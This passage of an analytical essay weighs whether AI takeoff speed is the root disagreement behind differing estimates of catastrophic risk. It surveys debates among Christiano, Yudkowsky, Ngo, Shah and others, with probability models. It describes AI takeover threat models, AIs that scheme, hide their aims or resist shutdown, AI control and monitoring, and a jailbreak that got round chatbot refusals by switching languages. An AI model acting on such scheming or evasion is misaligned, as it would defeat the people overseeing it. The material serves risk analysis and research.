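Christiano looks like the opposite exception. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described two ways people could lose control without any sudden jump. In one, companies and governments use AI to improve whatever they can measure, such as profits or reported crime, and the measures slowly diverge from what people want until nobody can change course. In the other, some AI systems learn in training to seek influence, and they behave well while that helps them gain it. Then a war or some other shock causes many of them to fail at once, and people can't recover. Neither scenario requires one project to pull far ahead.

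His recent warnings are a less clear case. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened his Toronto lectures by defining an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the American military. If development continues at full speed, Christiano thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip". But he now expects the danger to come through a rapid intelligence explosion, as AI takes over AI research. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that when Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that September, he warned that rapid acceleration could lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

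It is therefore hard to cite Christiano in 2026 as someone who expects a slow takeoff and great danger, especially since a takeoff on that schedule would probably count as fast by his own 2018 definition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks Christiano's picture is remarkably close to one Christiano might have given in 2016, apart from the timing. If so, events have led Christiano to expect the danger sooner but have not changed his idea of how it would arise.

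We can also use Christiano's figures to separate his view of takeoff from his view of alignment. He told Patel that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and significantly more than a 10% chance of a takeover in that year if developers go at full speed. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his figures imply that a superintelligence built in such a hurry has more than a 30% chance of taking control (0.10 ÷ 0.33). Somebody who accepted his one-in-three chance of superintelligence but put its chance of taking control at 3% would arrive at a risk of only 1%. Much of the alarm comes from his opinion of alignment methods, none of which he gives better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence.

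Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to find the crux of their own disagreement in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), they agreed on more than Patel had expected. Erdil called their biggest disagreement the "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly on a fixed stock of computers that a decade of progress might take six months. He gave it a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Kokotajlo thought people would probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially, and Erdil did not.

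If Erdil raised his figure to 50%, his estimate of the risk could rise by at most 30 to 40 percentage points, and by that much only if he thought catastrophe was certain with such an explosion and impossible without one. If he thought an explosion added 20 points to the risk, his estimate would rise by 6 to 8 points. Another important crux, Patel noted, was how well AIs far more capable than people would treat them, and whether current AIs' fairly good behaviour is evidence about that. Both men still agreed that the world needs a workable plan under either forecast.

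Cotra's claim gets better support from William MacAskill, a philosopher who has written about how to prepare for an intelligence explosion. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year, though he gives a much larger explosion a 10–20% chance. He has said this guess might explain much of why he is more optimistic than Shulman.

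The table compares several of these views. The risk figures are for slightly different events over different periods, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Person | Expected takeoff | View of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Very fast growth, with the gains widely shared | Below 1% |
| MacAskill | Three to five years of AI progress in one year | 1–10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | Rapid intelligence explosion, possibly within a year | About 50% within three years at full speed |
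| Kokotajlo | Software-driven explosion more likely than not within three years | Loss of control probable unless companies slow down |
| Yudkowsky | Probably fast and local, but he thinks a gradual one would end the same way | Extinction nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods |

If we exclude Hanson, people who expect a faster takeoff also tend to expect more danger, much as Cotra says. Yudkowsky fits this pattern, but he says his conclusion doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Critics of his book disputed this.

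### Whether the 2025 book needs a sudden jump

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. Clara Collier replied in *More Was Possible*, a review from September 2025, that they can't be so sure of this without a fast takeoff. Collier takes the danger from superintelligence seriously, but she objected to the claim that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test" and will therefore fail. She thought this assumed that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn much by studying them. If progress is continuous, she wrote, people will have more than one shot. She found only two sentences on fast takeoff in the introduction and no defence of it. Yudkowsky had answered an earlier version of the review by denying that his arguments depended on fast takeoff.

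The alignment researcher Max Harms defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), where he pointed out that several main steps in its argument don't involve speed. These steps are that developers grow AI systems through training without understanding what goes on inside them, that the systems end up with aims nobody chose, and that power is useful for almost any aim. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger with a story about an AI called Sable, which Harms said can't improve itself much and doesn't become vastly superintelligent until people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that they could have told a story about thousands of AIs waiting for the right day to act together.

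Harms compared the situation to an asteroid detected so late that people get only one attempt to deflect it, even though everything they know about spacecraft is relevant. He agreed that a slow takeoff would help, because researchers could practise on weaker systems. But he argued that defeating a weaker AI that tries to take over is not the same as having experience with one that could succeed.

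Barnett, who catalogued definitions of takeoff in 2020, made the opposite case with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They asked why there should be a sharp line between AI too weak to resist control and AI strong enough to kill everyone. Microsoft, they observed, falls between the two, since nobody could easily switch it off and it couldn't easily conquer the world. They expected AI to pass through the same intermediate stage, where people could notice problems and correct them. They argued that OpenAI's models had become far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, found faults and fixed them.

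Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated this with an analogy about people who try to enslave dragons. They argued that it doesn't matter whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues answered that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed at which they mature would matter. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky adds that however slowly the dragons grow, and however many owners they have, people must learn to handle them while they are small and hope that the lessons still hold when they are big. He thinks that spreading the leap from small dragons to big ones over time, or cutting it into pieces, doesn't remove it.

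A slow takeoff reduces the risk only to the extent that people learn from the weaker systems along the way, which depends on how informative those systems are. Suppose that going from safe AI to dangerous AI in a single leap has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If the leap is split into ten steps, each with a 6.7% chance of disaster, the total is still about 50%, because 0.933<sup>10</sup> is about 0.5. If what people learn between steps halves the danger of every step, the total falls to about 29%.

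Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguished the level of ability at which AIs start plotting against people from the level at which they could win. If plotting starts well before AIs could win, researchers can catch them at it and test remedies. If it starts well after AIs have surpassed people at everything, then for a while people will have extremely capable assistants that aren't plotting, and can put them to work on alignment. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if the two levels are nearly the same. Shlegeris saw no strong argument that they are, though he called his reasoning not very robust.

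Harms suggested that the first AI to put much effort into scheming might also be the first that could succeed, because an AI that can't yet take over gains nothing by thinking about how to do it. Then a small, predictable improvement in ability could bring a large change in behaviour. He didn't claim that this would happen, and said he had heard people argue it both ways. But the possibility means that continuous progress on tests of ability doesn't guarantee continuous progress in what researchers learn about an AI's motives.

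In the comments on Harms's post, Collier withdrew her claim that the book depended on foom. She still thought it required a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems. She cited Sable, the AI in the book's story, which works out how to escape when it gets its first chance to think for a whole night. Another commenter replied that earlier models in the story had also had such thoughts, and that Sable was just the first able to act on them. Collier then asked why lessons from the earlier models wouldn't help contain Sable if it only did more of what they had done.

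The commenter answered that people have misjudged their safeguards many times. For example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. Collier found this more persuasive than the book's argument, but she said it showed that people should be very careful, not that they were bound to fail.

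By then the argument was mostly about certainty. Collier said she would agree with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone would die. She also doubted that every superintelligence could conquer the world, because biologists had told her that the bioengineering in such stories would take many slow experiments. MacAskill also objected to the confidence, asking how anyone could be sure that alignment work, if merely insufficient now, would stay insufficient after people had added the labour of nearly human-level AIs and any extra time they could gain.

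For Collier, then, whether doom is certain depends on the speed of takeoff, but whether the danger is unacceptable apparently does not. Cotra gives takeoff speed a broader role. Takeoff speed would still matter a good deal for policy if a worldwide halt to AI development made sense only when every other plan was sure to fail.

### What a three-year window would change

Shlegeris has roughly estimated how much takeoff speed affects the risk. Someone from MIRI asked whether having three years to work with nearly human-level AIs before superintelligence arrived would change the conclusion. Shlegeris said it would make a takeover look about three times less likely. During those years, the importance of AI would be far more obvious to everyone, and people could study the AIs for signs of misalignment, use them for research, and perhaps rely on them for jobs too dangerous to give to a superintelligence.

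Even a factor of three doesn't necessarily bring Shlegeris closer to Yudkowsky. In the same discussion, he put the overall chance of a takeover at about 35%. Suppose for illustration that he thinks there is a 25% chance of no such window. His estimates of the risk must then be about 70% without a window and 23% with one, since 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.23 is about 0.35. Suppose also that Yudkowsky's estimate is 95% in either case.

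| What both believe about the window | Shlegeris | Yudkowsky | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps his own view | 35% | 95% | 60 points |
| There will certainly be a three-year window | 23% | 95% | 72 points |
| There will certainly be no window | 70% | 95% | 25 points |

On these numbers, takeoff is a strong crux for Shlegeris but not for Yudkowsky. Agreeing on a fast takeoff would close more than half of the gap between their risk estimates, but agreeing on a slow one would widen it. Whether takeoff is their root disagreement therefore depends partly on which of them is right about it.

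The size of the benefit also depends on beliefs about alignment. Another participant in the exchange thought there was about a 60% chance that AIs would not scheme until some time after they had surpassed the best human experts at nearly everything. He thought there was about a 35% chance that this would be true and that people would also have enough time to hand alignment research over to those AIs successfully, which implies a chance of nearly 60% for the second condition if the first holds. Someone who thought that AIs would start scheming much earlier and hide it well might expect the same three years but far less benefit from them.

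Someone on the MIRI side found all such hopeful stories unconvincing and thought that if one failed, the others probably would too. He preferred to push for a halt to AI development and saw little reason for a short public explanation to distinguish fast takeoffs from slow ones. Shlegeris thought the distinction should be made even if the recommendation stayed the same. He compared leaving it out to warning Americans of an invasion on the east coast without knowing which coast the enemy will choose. The country might need a bigger army in either case, but people would have a wrong picture of the threat and find it harder to judge the warning.

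In 2020, Ngo doubted that the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky mattered much in practice. He wrote that even settling it completely would have "relatively few implications for AI safety work", because Christiano's gradual takeoff was already much faster than anything in mainstream forecasts. He thought it more useful to compare both scenarios with those forecasts. Cotra similarly observed that the widest gap is between people who expect a takeoff and people who expect none. People on either side of that gap have since disagreed over whether AI is a "normal technology".

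Ngo's remark holds up less well for the choice of research. Redwood Research works on control, which uses monitoring and other safeguards to get useful work out of AIs that may be hostile. This approach makes most sense if there is a period when AIs are capable enough to help but too weak to defeat the safeguards. Control could make a great deal of alignment research possible if that period lasts three years, but there would hardly be time to use it if the period lasts a weekend.

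Cotra told Wiblin that uncontrollably powerful superintelligence might arrive a year or less after AI research was automated. She was still fairly optimistic about using each generation of AI to help control the next, provided that companies moved enough of their AI labour from making AI smarter to making it safe. No company had committed to moving a particular share.

### How a slow takeoff could be harder

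A slow takeoff gives competitors time to catch up, so more companies and governments are likely to have powerful AI before anyone has worked out how to make it safe. If each project has a 95% chance of keeping its AI under control, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that twenty projects all succeed is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. That figure is too pessimistic if the nineteen well-behaved AIs can stop the other one, as Hanson would expect institutions to do, and too optimistic if competition makes every project less careful than it would have been alone.

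People also get used to gradual change. If AI becomes a little more capable every month without a catastrophe, the public may conclude that the people giving warnings are alarmists. By the time the danger was clear, armies, hospitals and power companies might depend on the systems that someone needed to switch off. A serious but limited accident might instead make strict safety rules seem like common sense, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power.

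## The beliefs about intelligence and evidence beneath the takeoff dispute

Yudkowsky thinks a gradual takeoff would end as badly as an abrupt one, so his pessimism must rest on something besides speed. Much of it seems to rest on his view of intelligence, the subject of his first conversations with Ngo in September 2021. Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any of his arguments the main one, because he chooses them to address whatever the other person doubts. An argument can therefore take up most of a conversation without being the main reason for his view.

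### Plans that resist correction

Ngo hoped that AI would become good enough at research to help solve alignment before it became able to take over the world. He suggested that an AI trained mainly to make predictions might understand the world better than people do without doing much to pursue goals in it.

Yudkowsky replied that such help would be enough only if it led to what he calls a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He thought the first developers of AGI would have three months to two years to carry one out, at best. To indicate how much power this would take, he gave the example of microscopic self-copying machines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI, though he said he didn't actually plan to do this. He argued roughly as follows that any AI capable of such an act would be dangerous:

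1. A plan that changes the world's course has to work in many different circumstances, including ones nobody foresaw.
2. To produce such a plan, an AI must search for courses of action that reach the goal in spite of obstacles.
3. People who try to switch the AI off or change its goal are obstacles too.
4. The AI will therefore tend to get round them, unless its makers find a way to build in an exception.

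Yudkowsky calls this kind of search "consequentialism". A "corrigible" AI would let people correct it even if they had given it the wrong goal. His colleague Soares compared the problem to aiming a laser, in a passage that MIRI reproduces in its index. A laser that can hit a distant target through fog and mirrors has to keep refocusing and changing direction. A corrigible laser would have to do the same, except when a person is making the fog.

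Ngo asked whether an AI could simply write down plans for people to read. Yudkowsky said that asking for a planner that wasn't consequentialist was like asking for "nonwet water", because the danger comes from the search for a plan that works, no matter who carries it out. He suggested imagining a mindless, faulty time machine that emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. If killing its operators would lead to more paperclips, it will emit an output that kills them.

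Shah at first took this to mean that any sufficiently powerful plan was dangerous, even one from a well-meaning source. In the last exchange MIRI published, he concluded that Yudkowsky meant only that reading a plan adds little safety, because an AI with bad aims would choose a plan that looked convincing. Soares agreed that if an AI did nothing but produce plans for reaching a given goal corrigibly, most of the problem would be solved. The four steps therefore aren't enough to predict disaster unless Yudkowsky also shows that training will fail to give the AI the aims its makers intended.

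### Whether the abstraction predicts much

Ngo doubted that consequentialism was a good guide to the AI systems people would build. When he and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion on 14 September, Ngo compared consequentialism to recursive self-improvement, which Yudkowsky had stressed in 2008. AI had since become far more capable by a different route, as researchers applied much more computing power to fairly simple methods. Ngo concluded that even powerful abstractions become less useful when applied to a messy world.

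Yudkowsky thought he had made "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter". He compared himself to someone who warns a start-up that serving a million users will be difficult, when the company is about to fail because it can't hire enough programmers. The warning may still be true. Ngo answered that a forecast also needs the premise that nothing else will make the argument irrelevant first, and that this premise had been false. Yudkowsky accepted that people should state this premise openly.

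Ngo's argument is stronger on forecasting. Consequentialism might describe very advanced AI perfectly but be little help in predicting what the AI systems that first transform research will be like. Yudkowsky could still reply that very advanced AI will arrive eventually, and that his argument about controlling it will apply then.

### Shallow cognition and deep generality

Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, which work on problems close to those in its training. He contrasted these with deep problem-solving patterns that carry over to quite different fields. Our ancestors evolved to chip handaxes and deal with one another, and we use much the same mental equipment to prove theorems.

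One way to tell a shallow system from a deep one is to give it a problem slightly outside its training. Yudkowsky wanted to say that a shallow system might learn to multiply 27 by 18 but be unable to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. He admitted that Codex had shown the two tasks to be more closely related than his example implied.

He also argued that a system trained to drive red cars very well would be able to drive blue ones, though you might get it to refuse. He thought scientific research and taking over the world were related in a similar way, and that people who don't know what the two have in common will overestimate how easily they can get one without the other.

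Ngo thought they were less alike, because evolution had shaped people to seek power much more than to do science. He imagined an AI that was excellent at experiments lasting a few hours or days but lost track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to work for longer. Yudkowsky didn't expect such a limit to be reliable. He recalled a language model that learned from passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle about 4,000.

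Ngo also doubted that there was a sharp line between the two kinds of thinking. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he observed that AI had met several famous challenges, including chess, without the generality people had expected it to need. He also described a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. To memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them at a higher level of abstraction, so depth could develop gradually.

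Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to a testable disagreement in October. Ngo expected that before anyone built AGI, AI would become better at research than a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Such a person has general intelligence, and Yudkowsky had long said that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein was small. Ngo thought it would be a strange coincidence if AI without much generality got stuck inside that gap. Yudkowsky suspected that such AI would get stuck below the gap.

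Ngo proposed having people study an economics textbook for a month and then testing them against GPT-3. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks in that way, so a fairer test would have people read a thousand online arguments about inflation and practise imitating them. A well-reviewed scientific paper by an AI wouldn't have impressed him much either, because he thought people already published many papers that added nothing to science. Ngo said this wasn't unreasonable but made tests harder to find.

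This argument about intelligence led back to takeoff. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between AGI of roughly human ability and AGI that would destroy the world if someone ran it on enough computers. Soares thought one crux was how useful shallow AI would become before anything dangerous happened, and said he wouldn't be surprised if this "spiraled back into the gradualness debate". Shah expected AI's rules of thumb to gradually become less shallow until they amounted to the planning Yudkowsky feared. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

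But a core of generality would not guarantee a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky thought AI might improve for months, or perhaps a couple of years, before it could reach superintelligence on its own. Ngo argued that people would smooth out thresholds by doing whatever AI couldn't yet do. He suggested that human culture had caused an abrupt change partly because our ancestors had no other intelligent species to learn from.

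Events since 2021 have mostly favoured Ngo. Yudkowsky told Shah that he didn't expect models trained on text alone to learn engineering reasoning at the level of a smart human before the world ended, though he said even fairly small changes in design might change that. Language models now write most of the code at the companies that build them. AI's successes in mathematics count less against him, because he could accept that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. But either language models have been acquiring deep patterns gradually, or shallow patterns are useful for much more than he thought. In either case, a further threshold could still lie ahead.

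### Whether good behaviour carries over as far as ability

Shah and Yudkowsky discussed an AI that learns from tasks too easy to be dangerous, such as answering messages, while people grade its replies. Its makers then use it for something far more powerful. Yudkowsky expected its ability to carry over to the new task and its corrigibility to fail. Shah saw no strong reason to expect disaster, though he saw no particular reason to expect the AI to be safe.

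Soares explained the difference by arguing that ways of thinking that help in many fields have a simple structure, and that nearly every training problem rewards them. He said the values people want an AI to have don't follow from the problems, have no simple boundary, and are further removed from what the training rewards. Shah answered that many human values are implicit in internet text, and that training on people's judgments isn't very far removed from training on their values. He added that an advanced AI would probably already understand the relevant concepts, so training would only have to connect them to its behaviour.

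Shah also used the car example to support the opposite conclusion. Nobody would conclude that robots trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones, and good behaviour might carry over to new tasks for the same reason. The analogy is therefore inconclusive without an explanation of why obedience is a less general pattern than planning.

MIRI had tried to describe mathematically an ideal agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. Soares wrote that they had wanted to show that the conflict between corrigibility and effective planning was only superficial, but had failed. This is evidence that corrigibility is hard to specify for an agent that consistently maximises one measure of value. It is weaker evidence about trained AI systems, since Shah doubted that AGI had to be coherent enough to rule out corrigibility.

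Yudkowsky's other evidence was that natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people don't make that their goal. Christiano has argued that animal breeding is a better comparison. He thinks careful breeders who selected people for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely get both, at least across the present range of human ability. Carlsmith continues the dispute in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He looks for enough control over AIs' motives and options to use their labour.

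Shah suggested three reasons why someone might expect to learn little from AI that is still under control. It might lack the core of general intelligence, it might behave well only until it is strong enough to rebel, or a fast takeoff might leave little time to study the last safe systems. Only the last reason is about speed. Others expect rapid progress and misalignment to come together. *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (Jimenez, 2023) reports that Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture saw discontinuity as a core difficulty of alignment. He meant that AI's abilities would rise rapidly while its behaviour moved far from what people were aiming for.

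### Trends, tested models and mechanisms

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed in 2008 about which concepts to trust. Hanson distrusted "unvetted abstractions", concepts that nobody had tried out on familiar cases before applying them to the far future. Economists had used growth models on many real economies, but nobody had observed a mind redesigning itself.

On 8 December, the day after Hanson wrote *Wrapping Up*, Yudkowsky tried to identify the true source of their disagreement. He argued that Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers was no better tested than his own equation for researchers who run on their own chips, since both applied mathematics to conditions nobody had seen. He also said Hanson's objection left him little to talk about, because his whole argument concerned what happens when someone changes the design of a mind.

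Yudkowsky was right that familiar mathematics doesn't make a model reliable in unfamiliar conditions. But economists had at least checked some parts of Hanson's model, while no one had measured the strength of Yudkowsky's feedback loop. Hanson's rule protects people from persuasive stories, but it also leaves out any important factor that is truly new.

Yudkowsky then considered how two people who respect each other's reasoning can go on disagreeing. Suppose Ann says there is an 80% chance that a fair coin has landed heads. Bob can infer that her evidence favours heads by 4:1. If Bob then says 25%, the odds for heads have moved from 4:1 to 1:3, so Ann can infer that his evidence favours tails by 12:1. She should accept his figure, but only if he gave her evidence its full weight. Hanson didn't give full weight to reasoning about how minds work internally, and Yudkowsky didn't give full weight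 to precedents from economic history, so neither could take the other's conclusion as a fair summary of everything both of them knew.

The same difference came up in 2021 in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. Shulman sided with Christiano on discontinuities because AI Impacts had worked hard to find big jumps and nuclear weapons were an extreme case. He noted that even with nuclear weapons, the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the decade that followed.

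Ngo asked what surprising predictions Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism had made in advance. He wanted to distinguish precise concepts from "evocative metaphors", and he suspected that the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity was one of the metaphors. Yudkowsky thought advance predictions were the wrong test. Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune, he argued, but probability theory has led to no similar discovery, and we judge it by whether a situation fits its assumptions. Ngo replied that he first had to know whether consequentialism was clear enough to fit anything.

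Einstein is a natural example for people who trust reasoning about mechanisms, since he made a lot of progress with little new data. A commenter on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* accepted that Einstein had used reasoning to narrow a large set of possible theories to a small one. But the commenter pointed out that physicists get a great deal of evidence without having to look for it. Someone whose theory of gravity predicts that objects fall away from each other finds out immediately that it's wrong, and AI safety researchers have no such check.

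These habits affect estimates of risk directly, as well as through beliefs about takeoff. Someone who trusts trends may expect AI to improve smoothly and also expect engineers to fix its faults, as they usually have with other technologies. Yudkowsky compares alignment to rocketry, where the forces are so large that engineers have to constrain every part of the design, and the first few rockets still explode. Shah wondered whether this amounted to assuming the worst wherever nobody had proved that things would go well, though he called the thought uncharitable.

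### One cause for both speed and failure

If intelligence has a compact core, a system that finds it might gain many abilities at once, which would make takeoff fast. Safety methods that worked on earlier systems might also fail on this one, because the earlier systems lacked the core. Fast takeoffs would then tend to coincide with alignment failures even if speed itself did no harm.

Suppose the probability of a compact core is 0.5. If there is one, a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.9, and so does failed alignment. If there isn't, each has a probability of 0.2. Suppose also that once we know whether there is a core, we learn nothing more about alignment from the speed of takeoff.

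| Outcome | With a core | Without a core | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, alignment fails | 0.405 | 0.020 | 0.425 |
| Fast takeoff, alignment succeeds | 0.045 | 0.080 | 0.125 |
| Slow takeoff, alignment fails | 0.045 | 0.080 | 0.125 |
| Slow takeoff, alignment succeeds | 0.005 | 0.320 | 0.325 |

The probability of a fast takeoff is 0.55, and the probability that alignment fails given a fast takeoff is 0.425/0.55, or about 0.77. Given a slow takeoff, it is 0.125/0.45, or about 0.28. A treaty that slowed every takeoff would leave the overall risk of alignment failure at 0.55, because it would not change what intelligence is like. Someone who looked only at the two conditional probabilities might support the treaty because they expected the risk to fall to 0.28.

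Now suppose A gives a compact core a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1, but they agree on everything else in the model. A puts both a fast takeoff and failed alignment at 0.83, and B puts both at 0.27. They would probably say that they disagreed about takeoff. How far A's estimate of the risk moves depends on why A comes to expect a slow takeoff:

| What happens to A | A's probability of a core | A's risk |
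|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| A learns that a chip shortage will slow any takeoff | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| A sees a slow takeoff that nothing outside AI research has held back | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| A adopts B's view of intelligence | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Only the last change closes the whole gap. In this model, the root disagreement is about the core. Takeoff looks like the root disagreement because people's views on takeoff follow from their views on the core.

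### Telling this apart from harm done by speed

In a rival model, speed itself causes the added risk. Failure has a probability of 0.77 in any fast takeoff and 0.28 in any slow one, whether or not intelligence has a core. Both models give the same relation between speed and failure, so even a long record of takeoff speeds and outcomes wouldn't distinguish them. The treaty would cut the risk to 0.28 in the rival model but leave it unchanged in the other.

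The best evidence would therefore come from delays unrelated to how intelligence works, such as those caused by an export ban or an earthquake that closed a chip factory. If speed does harm, models that arrive after such a delay should misbehave less than equally capable models that arrived on schedule, because researchers had longer to study their predecessors. If a core explains everything, the delay should make no difference. Delays that companies choose would be poor evidence, since a company might slow down because its models were already behaving badly.

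Researchers could also fix a fault in a weak model, apply the same method to stronger ones, and record when it stops working. If extra months of research produce methods that keep working on more capable models, time is valuable. If every method fails at about the same level of ability, however long people worked on it, the core becomes a better explanation. Evidence that training in one subject improves a model's ability in distant subjects, but that its good behaviour doesn't carry over to them, would strengthen that explanation further.

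The truth could easily be a mixture. Shlegeris thinks that three years with nearly human-level AIs would make a takeover less likely, and his reasons are benefits of having more time. But such a window would also be evidence against a sudden core, so part of any reduction in the risk could come from what people learned about intelligence.

### Takeoff as a gauge

Someone who accepts the common-cause model can still argue that takeoff is worth debating, because it is easier to observe than the nature of intelligence and provides evidence about it, just as a barometer helps predict storms without causing them. With the original figures, seeing a fast takeoff raises the probability of a core from 0.5 to 0.82, and seeing a slow one lowers it to 0.11.

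Christiano's 2018 essay supports this reply. He wrote that the main disagreement was about what would happen *before* anyone had a superintelligent AI, a period people can watch. Within days of a new result on Atari games, Christiano and Yudkowsky could treat it as evidence about takeoff, while Ngo and Yudkowsky struggled to agree on what a test of deep generality would look like.

Takeoff speed is weaker evidence about whether intelligence has a core if other things can also affect it. Suppose there is an even chance that regulation or a shortage of chips will slow takeoff whether or not there is a core. Unless we can tell whether this has happened, seeing a slow takeoff lowers the probability of a core only to 0.38. The choice of measure matters too. When Yudkowsky suspected that talk of GDP concealed a deeper crux, he was partly complaining that GDP is a poor measure. On his view, the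 economy and even AI research could advance gradually for years before somebody found the core, and people reassured by the gradual progress would learn of their mistake very late.

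## Whether the debates reached the question independently

Hanson and Yudkowsky, Christiano and his readers, and the people in MIRI's chatrooms all ended up arguing about takeoff, but not independently. They had read one another's work, and Yudkowsky took part in two of the three debates. Their shared focus is therefore weaker evidence that takeoff is the root disagreement than it would be if they had come to the topic separately.

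### Who took what from whom

Between his two debates, in 2013, Yudkowsky wrote a long paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which covered much of the same ground as the 2008 debate. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the paper recounts a partly hypothetical argument with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected Moore's Law to continue unchanged after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked why minds that think a million times faster than ours should need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. If only their thinking time mattered, they would need about 47 seconds. This argument repeats his 2008 scenario of researchers who run on their own chips, but assumes a larger speedup.

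Christiano wrote *Takeoff speeds* largely as a set of replies. After stating his own argument, he answered at least eight reasons for expecting a fast takeoff, each with a "summary of my response". Two of those reasons, the gap between chimpanzees and humans and recursive self-improvement, had been central to Yudkowsky's case in 2008. In the comments, Christiano called Hanson a central example of someone who expects a slow takeoff, though he rejected many of Hanson's detailed claims. He also said he had written the essay partly to prompt someone to make a case for fast takeoff that made sense to him, because people seemed to believe in it for wildly different reasons.

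Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) begin their conversation with Yudkowsky's notes on that essay. He complained there that the discussion was shallow compared with his 2013 paper, and he twice placed events on an "Eliezer-Hanson axis". Thirteen years after the first debate, he was still judging events by whether they fit his position or Hanson's, though he was now arguing with Christiano. He also doubted that the topic mattered much, asking at one point, "how does this modify that we all die?"

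Scott Alexander, who wrote a popular account of the 2021 exchange, had followed the 2008 debate as a blog reader. He compares the 2008 debate's status among transhumanists to that of the Lincoln-Douglas debates. He writes that the "gradualist torch" passed from Hanson to Christiano, who revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones. He adds that Christiano is a gradualist only by comparison, since he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Alexander also mentions that Christiano and Cotra are married, which is relevant here only because Cotra's view that takeoff is at the heart of the disagreement might otherwise look like an outsider's.

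The debaters shared examples as well as arguments, so even when they reasoned separately, they often reasoned from the same few cases. Alexander describes them as playing "reference class tennis", in which one side says AI takeoff will be slow like the industrial revolution and the other says it will be fast like the step from chimpanzees to humans. He notes that in a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky had already listed most of the comparisons made in 2021.

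### How much a repeated opinion adds

A second doctor's opinion is worth less if she read the first doctor's diagnosis before examining you. She might still catch a mistake, but she might also repeat it because she was looking for what the first doctor had found.

We can put a rough number on this. Treat each debate as an imperfect estimate of how much of the disagreement about risk comes from takeoff. Suppose there are *n* equally reliable estimates, and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are always identical. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of all *n* has a variance of

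σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For three debates with *r* = 0.8, this is 3/2.6, or about 1.15. The 0.8 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *r* for these debates. If *r* were 0.5, the three would count as 1.5, and if it were 0.2, as about 2.1.

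Holding more debates among the same people helps very little. At *r* = 0.8, no number of debates can raise the effective number above 1/0.8, or 1.25. But one equally reliable estimate from somebody with unrelated errors would raise it from 1.15 to 2.15, if we weighted the estimate properly.

Whether the debates were independent can make a large difference to the conclusion. Suppose that each independent debate ending at takeoff speed would double the odds that it is the root disagreement. Three independent debates would multiply the odds by eight, raising a probability of 50% to 89%. If the three count as only 1.15 independent debates, they would multiply the odds by about 2.2, raising the probability from 50% to 69%.

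An exchange in the comments on Christiano's essay illustrates the same principle. One reader, who already knew Christiano's view, said the essay had made a gradual takeoff seem less likely to them, because they had expected a post with this much thought behind it to be more convincing. Christiano agreed with the reasoning and replied that people who know his views should move away from them half the time when they hear his arguments. They have already taken into account that he holds the view, so they should change their minds only if the argument is better or worse than they expected. Similarly, someone who knows that Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in 2008 learns little from his arguing about it again in 2021.

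But the formula is about shared errors, and people can also agree because they have all noticed something true. We can't infer how high *r* is from the fact that Christiano had read Hanson. It might even be fairly low, since people on opposite sides of a debate have a motive to find each other's mistakes.

### What the debaters had already agreed about

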